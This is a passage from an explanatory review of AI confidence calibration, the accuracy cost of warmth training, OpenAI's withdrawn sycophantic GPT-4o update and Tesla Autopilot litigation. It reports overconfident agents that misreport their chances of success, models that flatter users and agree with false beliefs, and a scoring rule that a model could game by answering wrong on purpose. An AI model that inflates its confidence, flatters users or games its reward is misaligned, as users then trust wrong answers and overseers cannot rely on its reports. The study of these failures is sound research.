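A stated confidence of 98% was almost exactly right for one model and 14 percentage points too high for another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported at least 90% confidence in only 1.9% of its runs, and it was right in all of those. Someone who switched from Opus 5.5 to Gemini 3 Flash and kept interpreting stated confidence the same way would trust the new model far too much.

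A model's calibration on one task doesn't carry over to another either. GPT-6 Sol was slightly underconfident about land, but *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found it 8 to 16 points overconfident on medical questions.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The two best models had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

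That comparison is harsher than it seems, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24, which is worse than the guesser's score. But no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show badly misplaced confidence.

Newer models are sometimes much better calibrated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. Among those added in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was off by 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

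AI models can still be very overconfident on the hardest tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of solving. They excluded 13 problems, some because they had already been solved, and let the model try the other 87. The model had put its chance of solving each problem at 62% on average, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9.

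Solving nine open problems is impressive, and the model's confidence was still useful for choosing which problems to try. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. Part of the gap between its confidence and its success rate may come from how the problems were chosen. A model that picks the problems to which it gives the best chances will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the object is worth.

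Agents that write software show a similar pattern. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time and achieved it 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to rank tasks better than estimates made after it, although the agent had less information beforehand. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

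### Does the number reflect anything inside the model?

Critics can object that a stated percentage is only more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it. The bug-hunting finding supports this view, because a percentage that reported a fixed internal quantity shouldn't depend so much on how someone asks. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also warn that stated numbers may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

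*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the confidence a model stated as a number with the probability it gave to the words of its answer, using exam questions in African languages and in English. The two measures had about the same calibration error in English, but in the African languages the error was 56 points for stated confidence and 43 for the internal probability. A display of stated confidence would therefore be less reliable for speakers of these languages than for English speakers using the same model. *MetaFaith* (2025) found a similar problem with hedges in ordinary words, which models largely fail to match to their internal uncertainty.

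Other internal signals may be more useful. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used patterns in the model's internal activity during a task to predict whether the agent would succeed. These predictions beat methods based on the agent's output, though only in three fairly small open models.

The objection is a good reason not to read "90%" as a report of an inner feeling of certainty, but a weaker reason to discard the number. Users need the number to rise and fall with the chance that the answer is right, and testers can check that without looking inside the model. The internal probability is unreliable too, with an error of 43 points. A model that reasons at length has usually reached an answer before it writes the final version, so it assigns those last words a probability of almost 100% even when the reasoning was weak.

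### Training for honest confidence

Ordinary training on problems with known answers gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. A guess costs nothing, and neither does bluster. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty. If the model states confidence q (between 0 and 1), it now earns

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
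- −q² for a wrong answer

Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.40 points if its stated confidence is 100%, 0.45 if it is 50% and 0.49 if it is 70%. In general, if the chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

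Another common penalty, which uses logarithms, also rewards honest confidence but lacks the second property. Under it, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 if the model states 0% confidence. A model could therefore learn to give wrong answers on purpose and state 0% confidence in them.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, with 7 billion adjustable numbers, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so there was often good reason to doubt its answers.

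| Training | Right | Calibration error | Ranking score | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 40 points |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 21 points |

The ordinarily trained model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points and a ranking score of 0.50. A model that said "100%" every time would get the same figures. The penalty largely fixed the calibration and ranking with almost no loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, it halved the calibration error to 21 points, which is still twice that of the invented agent, so a developer can't train a model on one subject and assume that its confidence will be well calibrated on another.

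A related method treats confidence as a bet, so a confident answer earns a large reward if it is right and a large penalty if it is wrong. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to train agents for medical diagnosis. Such methods can reward only the confidence values that a model tries, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that a model that keeps repeating the same few values explores too little. It proposes fine-tuning the model first so that it uses a better range of values.

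Damani and colleagues measured the model but not its users. Users who can check a source or ask an expert would probably gain more from honest confidence than the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation did, but a separate experiment is needed to test this.

A model that reports its confidence accurately also has to act on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. For example, a pill robot that says "60%" and hands over the tablet anyway may be perfectly calibrated, but it leaves an 80-year-old woman to decide what to do with the number. Its designers could instead have it turn on a lamp and take another picture.

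## Experiments on models: what training for warmth does to accuracy

The warm and neutral chatbots in the quiz experiment differed only in wording, but developers who want a warm chatbot often train the model itself, which can also change its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and compared their mistakes before and after (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026). An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), contains many of the detailed figures.

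### How the researchers made the models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as how much its outputs lead users to infer good intentions, an idea they take from the stereotype content model. They trained models to express empathy, use informal language and words such as "we", and include phrases that validate the user.

The researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They sampled evenly across six types of request, including factual questions, coding and requests that ChatGPT had refused, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply as if the user's "closest and most supportive friend" were speaking. Its instructions were to keep all the facts and add little length, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. "Warmth" in this study therefore includes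 some approval of the user as well as a friendly tone.

The researchers fine-tuned 2024 versions of Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on these replies. Warmth rose most during the first two passes through the data, so they tested the models after the second pass.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with an automatic score, SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a much older language model, to calculate whether a reply is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". This score may be a poor guide to how people hear a reply. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had people rate the empathy of different replies to the same question. The reply with the higher score was the one people rated more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than chance. But empathy isn't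 quite the same as warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues also confirmed with human raters that their trained models sounded warmer.

The models then answered four sets of questions in their own words:

- 500 trivia questions (TriviaQA)
- 500 questions that invite a common misconception (TruthfulQA)
- 500 medical exam questions, reworded so that the user asks about a relative (MedQA)
- 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation (from a test called MASK)

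In some versions, the user also mentioned feeling sad, admiring the model or having a career at stake. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. GPT-4o marked the replies, and agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time. Its instructions were lenient, since a reply passed if any part matched the correct answer.

### How many more mistakes the warm models made

Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer to plain questions by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

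Some of the mistakes were unrelated to pleasing the user. When a user asked which was the deadliest war the United States didn't take part in, the GPT-4o trained for warmth named the Second World War, then mentioned the country's significant role in it.

The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The preprint's results for each model explain most of the difference. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost:

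| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Simple average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The averages differ slightly from the published ones, which come from a regression that adjusts for the model and question set. Across the 18 kinds of message, the loss reached 10 points in only about a third of the combinations of model and message, and nearly all of these involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. A loss of 7.43 points is therefore a better estimate for an ordinary question than the range of 10 to 30 points, which describes the worse cases.

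In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described the result as "up to 30% less accurate", which does not distinguish percentages from percentage points. The worst case in the table was Qwen-32B, whose accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a loss of 27.5 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms. On plain questions, average accuracy across the five models fell from about 81% to 75%, a relative loss of 8%.

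The effect of sadness also varied by model. Sadness made the gap much larger in the two Llama models and Qwen-32B, but smaller in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so a developer can't assume that sad users will be the worst affected.

Only part of the 11-point gap for false beliefs is sycophancy. The gap is an average over messages with and without an emotional or other personal remark. In the same regression, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added about 3.4 points to the gap.

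### What the controls rule out

Training can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several further tests.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. This makes it unlikely that training erased what the larger models knew. But a model could do well on multiple-choice questions and still make mistakes when writing a friendly paragraph.

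The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a general loss of safeguards probably doesn't explain the errors. But in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training increased the rate of harmful answers in two of four small models. They trained the models on ShareGPT replies made warm by the same method and tested them on harder prompts, which had drawn harmful answers from the original models between 37% and 94% of the time.

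Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' 877, and longer replies were slightly more accurate. After adjusting for length, the average increase in errors was still 6.99 points.

The most informative control was training for a cold style. The researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and message. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. If the conversations or fine-tuning itself had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have lost accuracy too.

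The cold-trained models are an imperfect control for three reasons. Their replies were colder but also more concise and direct, which may help accuracy. On plain questions, cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 7.1 points and warm training lowered it by 4.8, so more than half of the difference between the two versions came from the cold one improving. The researchers also had to train the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one to keep training stable. They made no cold version of Mistral-Small, the model whose accuracy on plain questions fell most after warm training.

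Refusals also complicate the comparison. The original Llama-70B declined about 4.5% of the medical questions and its warm version almost none, and the researchers left declined questions out of the medical scores. If the original model declined mainly questions it would have got wrong, excluding them makes it look a little more accurate than it was.

Finally, in their preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three models to be warm, without fine-tuning them. This did not consistently reduce accuracy. Accuracy sometimes fell, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B when users stated false beliefs, so fine-tuning isn't necessary for the effect. But Llama-70B became more accurate in 15 of the 18 kinds of message, including a gain of 4.4 points on plain questions.

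### Training on the same chats without the warmth

The study lacks one obvious comparison, a model trained on the ShareGPT replies as ChatGPT originally wrote them. Shi and colleagues added it in October 2026. They enlarged the dataset to 15,870 conversations and trained three models with about 8 billion adjustable numbers each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One version of each learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. The table averages the change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points:

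| Question set | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on replies with no added warmth reduced accuracy as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is "distribution shift", meaning that the long chats used for training differ too much from the short factual questions in the tests.

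This criticism is serious and, for small models, convincing. It is weaker against the results for Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, where cold training on the same chats did little or no harm. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which gives a model more chance to lose old skills. Their Llama-8B lost 9 points on TruthfulQA after warm training, whereas the same model in the *Nature* study lost almost nothing on plain questions.

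Shi and colleagues also used different tests. Their TruthfulQA and MedQA questions were multiple-choice, the format in which most of the earlier warm models had shown no loss. Their sycophancy test couldn't detect much deterioration either, because the untrained models already sided with the user about 95% of the time. To settle the question, someone would have to train the original five models on unedited replies and then give them open questions from sad or mistaken users.

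### Why warmth might cost accuracy

One explanation is that models learn the trade-off from people. Friends soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other, so warm wording and agreement may often occur together in training text. Training a model to write more warmly could then also make it agree more.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, found a similar link without training any models. They had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model. Playing a character lowered overall agreement in the same nine models. Llama agreed with 36% of opinions without a character and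 5% on average with one. Even a kind character may therefore be less sycophantic than the model is without a character. The test measured agreement with opinions, not factual errors.

A second explanation is that a model's original training on people's ratings favoured agreeing with users over correcting them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that such training increases sycophancy when agreeable replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies. Ibrahim and colleagues used no ratings in their own training, so this explanation could apply only if their models already tended to agree with users and the warm examples strengthened that tendency.

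The rewriting prompt may have contributed in a similar way, because it included an instruction to validate users. A model trained on thousands of replies like "your feelings make sense" may become more likely to tell users "you're right". If so, training for a friendly tone without the validation might reduce accuracy much less.

The third possibility is that GPT-4o introduced some factual errors while rewriting the replies. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) asked models to add empathy to doctors' messages without changing their meaning. A medical expert found that the edited messages occasionally contained inaccurate or speculative statements, and the team had to write a stricter prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the rest, or about 220 replies, could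 plausibly contain a changed fact.

The cold models' results are evidence against this third explanation. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any facts lost in the first rewrite would be missing from the cold replies too, yet the cold models did well. However, the second rewrite could have removed some false reassurances that the first had added.

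None of these explanations accounts for all the results. If warmth training damaged the models' factual knowledge, they should make about as many errors whoever is asking, so this doesn't explain why users' sadness affected three of the models so much. A habit of sparing people's feelings explains that better, but it doesn't explain errors on plain trivia, where a correct answer wouldn't hurt anyone's feelings. Perhaps models also associate a chatty style with less careful writing, though nobody has tested this directly.

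### Attempts to keep both

The easiest remedy is a more selective instruction. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts produced the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tried. The selective prompt did little to reduce flattery, since the model still sided with the user in at least 89% of the sycophancy test under every prompt.

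They also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one version, every reply was warm. The other, called adaptive, used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for users seeking agreement, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. Training on the uniformly warm version lowered average accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by only about half a point, and the adaptive version by about two. Adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to these questions changed the warm models' scores by no more than 5 points, similar to the effect on models without this training.

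This seems to show that training for warmth can leave accuracy almost unchanged if the training data suits the task. But the examples came from datasets chosen to match the tests, and a company can't prepare in the same way for every question its customers will ask. On a MASK honesty test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm version scored 9 to 23 points below the untrained models in all three families. The adaptive version scored 7 to 29 points above the uniformly warm one in each family. Uniform warmth may therefore make a model less likely to stick to the right answer under pressure, even when it still knows that answer. The adaptive models, however, didn't always sound more empathetic than the untrained ones.

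Cheung and Yang instead rewrote the users' messages in the training conversations to sound sceptical and blunt, and paired them with warm replies that calmed the conversation down. After training, all four models were less likely to give harmful answers, and their warmth scores rose. When the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, safety improved but warmth didn't.

Cheung and Yang measured safety rather than factual accuracy, and scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly. They also relied on a SocioT-style score for warmth. One of their example replies is also safe but not candid: when a user asks how to torture someone, the improved model kindly replies that it isn't sure what the user means.

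A third approach alters the model's internal activity while it is answering. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for the patterns of activity that correspond to warmth and to sycophancy in Llama 2, a model from 2023, and tried to adjust them separately:

| Adjustment | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
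| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, ordinary method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, new method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Their method restored some of the warmth that the model lost along with its sycophancy, but the model was still colder than the original. Adding warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5, though a score that high had little room to rise. Warmth and sycophancy therefore seem to be overlapping but distinct traits in this model.

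### What the experiments leave open

No published study appears to have replicated the result or tested a remedy on a leading model from 2026. Size alone doesn't predict how much accuracy a newer model would lose. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the original five, lost 4.1 points on plain questions, but Llama-8B, the smallest, lost less. Newer models are more accurate overall, but they could still wrongly agree with a user who is sad or mistaken.

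The *Nature* study had no users either, so it can't show how many people would believe the wrong answers it counted. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers from a neutral chatbot and 58% from a warm one, as in the earlier example based on the quiz. The average error rate on plain questions was about 19% before warmth training and 25% after it, so people would accept about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions before the training and 15 after it. Nobody has measured this combined effect in one experiment.

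It is also unclear whether commercial training has the same effect. A large developer can reward warmth and accuracy together and test the result before release, which could reduce the loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, but that one case doesn't show that warmth caused the flattery. They expect many companies that make companion apps to use simple fine-tuning like theirs. These companies may train their models on more intimate conversations than ShareGPT's, which could increase the loss. But the harshest tests combined a sad remark, a false belief and a factual question in one message, which users may seldom do.

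## Deployed systems: product changes, accidents and agents' own reports

Records of released products include companies' accounts of updates they withdrew, regulators' rulings and evidence from trials. They cover actual injuries and sometimes hundreds of millions of users. They can show that a problem occurs and how serious it can get. They are much less useful for working out what caused it, because they rarely include a comparison with a different voice or name, or how common it is, because they seldom count the users who had no problem.

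### ChatGPT: too flattering, then too cold

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault may have reached far more people in a few days than all experiments on flattery combined.

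OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it said that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

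An invented example shows how this could happen without any faulty signal. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan, and training scores two possible replies:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favours the candid reply as long as the thumbs signal has less than 40% of the weight. Above 40%, it favours praise, even though the main signal still scores the candid reply higher.

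The flattery and the withdrawal are well documented, but OpenAI inferred the causes and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, and only the company could have run one.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

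An A/B test of this kind was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, which flattery increases. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted flattering models more and were more willing to use them again, so a company that tracks ratings and return visits will tend to record flattery as an improvement. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with personality or reliability block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. This is a sensible response, but it depends on managers being willing to block a popular product because of that impression.

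Four months later, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, many users made the opposite complaint, that the new model was cold. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. It then made GPT-5 friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question", and reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In November it released GPT-5.1, which was warmer by default and had more preset personalities, and in December it added settings for adjusting warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

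These events show that some people want a warm chatbot badly enough to protest, but not how many. Complaints can overstate demand because they tend to come from the people who feel most strongly. The 0.1% figure may understate it, since only paying users could choose GPT-4o and they had to look for it in a menu. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would be hundreds of thousands of people.

The April and August complaints may be compatible, since they could have come from different people, or from people who like a friendly manner but dislike flattery. OpenAI's changes since August are also based on the distinction between friendliness and flattery. However, its sycophancy test covers only part of the risk. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, a warm style made people more willing to agree with wrong answers, and a company can't detect that effect by testing the model alone. A warmth setting doesn't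 remove the effect either, because users who turn up the warmth can't tell whether they are checking answers less.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A product's name also signals competence. Buyers see it before they have driven the car, and unlike most such signals, it stays the same on a dry motorway and an unlit country road. Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. This is Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, so the driver must watch the road throughout. The word "autopilot" encourages people to liken the car to an aircraft that flies itself, and to trust it accordingly.

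California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over both names and a sentence on its website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published the advertisements and still could not in December 2025. An administrative judge found the names misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month.

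Tesla had already renamed its more advanced package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided a suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). By then it had also sued the DMV to overturn the ruling. Tesla argues that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser and, EVMagz reports, never proved that consumers believed the cars could operate without supervision.

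Tesla has a point about the evidence, because the DMV's announcements give no figure for how many buyers the names misled. They compare what Tesla wrote with what the cars could do, and on that comparison the names were plainly inaccurate. Comparing drivers before and after the name change might have provided a figure. But Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued the Autopilot feature altogether in the United States and Canada, so any change in drivers' behaviour could come from the different product rather than the different name.

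A lawsuit over a fatal crash produced some evidence on beliefs, much of it in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which ruled on which claims and experts could go before a jury. The order quotes the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, as concluding that the term "Autopilot" "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". NHTSA noted that other carmakers generally chose more cautious words, such as "assist". It also criticised the system's weak checks on attention and thought that its strong control of the car and ease of use invited confidence. The name was thus one of several cues that invited confidence, and NHTSA judged its effect rather than measuring it.

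The ruling also mentions a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%, or between 5% and 9% allowing for chance) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. If many people drive such cars, 7% of them could cause many accidents. To show that the name caused the mistake, a survey would also have to ask a similar group about the same car under another name. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims' side, believed that confusion about Autopilot had contributed to the crash, but she acknowledged that she had no scientific study or data showing that the term confused users.

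### What one driver believed

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on along a mostly unlit rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car from the system's limit of 45 miles per hour to 62, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning about them and did not brake.

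McGee's testimony before the trial shows a more complicated set of beliefs than "the car drives itself":

| Question | What McGee said he believed |
|---|---|
| Was the car self-driving? | No |
| Whose job was it to react to a stop sign? | His |
| Could the car stop in every situation? | No |
| Would it stop for a parked car? | Yes |

He described Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. His trust was about right for stop signs but much too high for parked cars. A survey that asked only whether the car could drive itself, as the German one apparently did, would have counted him among the well-informed 93%. Questions about a name may therefore miss the most important kind of overtrust, which is expecting too much of the system at a particular moment.

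It is hard to trace McGee's belief to the name. He said he had looked at information about the car and probably watched videos, including one in which drivers took their hands off the wheel. No evidence showed that he had seen the commercial in which Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", or had heard the predictions of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. At the roadside he told police that he had been using "cruise control". Six years later he testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Michigan Public, 2025). By then he knew how the crash had turned out and had reason to share the blame, so the later statement is weaker evidence of what he thought at the time. When he made the earlier statement, he was in shock and probably not choosing his words.

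His own experience with the car may have influenced him more than any word. In about three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Each time he ignored the warnings and arrived safely, he had a little more reason to think them unimportant. The car also let him use Autosteer on this road, although the manual restricted it to highways and limited-access roads with an attentive driver. A driver could reasonably assume that a feature works wherever it switches on. The victims' lawyers contrasted this with Cadillac's Super Cruise, which would not operate outside the conditions it was designed for.

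One display did accurately reflect the car's abilities. When McGee held down the accelerator, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. The message appeared silently, about 66 seconds before the crash. In Schlicker and Langer's terms, the cue was relevant and available, but it failed if McGee didn't detect it or didn't take it to mean that the car wouldn't stop for an obstacle.

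### What the verdict settled

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School (2025). The jury decided narrower questions than news reports implied by presenting the case as a judgment on Tesla's promises. Midpage's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), records that the judge had dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial, leaving the claims that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and had failed to warn of its dangers. Tesla's public statements still mattered, since WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written by a law firm that defends companies, lists them as a disputed basis for the punitive damages.

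The judge, Beth Bloom, called "Autopilot" a potentially confusing term in her ruling before the trial. At that stage, she had to read the evidence in the victims' favour and decide only whether a reasonable jury could agree with them. She rejected Tesla's argument that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. In her view, the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was not obvious to everyone.

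In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, that no car in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that he neither read nor followed its clear and repeated warnings. It also argued that the jury should not have heard Musk's remarks, which it said were about future cars. It warned that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so punishing the maker would discourage such features.

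That last argument is serious, because a single crash can't show whether Autopilot prevented more deaths than it caused, and a jury sees only the driver who crashed. But it defends the feature, not how Tesla presented it, since a company can sell the same technology under a plainer name. The appeal to warnings is even weaker for a driver with 23 strikeouts, because Tesla's own data showed that the warnings weren't working on him.

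Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before a federal appeals court and includes a July brief in which the Chamber, a business lobby, urges the court to throw out the verdict.

In a separate California lawsuit, buyers accuse Tesla of falsely claiming that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, which Tesla denies. A lower court let thousands of them sue together because they had probably seen the claim on Tesla's website. In October 2026 an appeals court reversed this because the buyers could not show that every one of them had been exposed to the claim. The judges did not rule on whether the claim was false (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving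 Claims*, 2026), and the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). Researchers who use sales or accident records face the same difficulty, because they can't estimate how a slogan affected people's trust without knowing who read it.

### Agents' reports on their own work

The main evidence of a software agent's performance is often its own report of what it did and what went wrong. A user without time to repeat the work has to judge the agent largely by that report.

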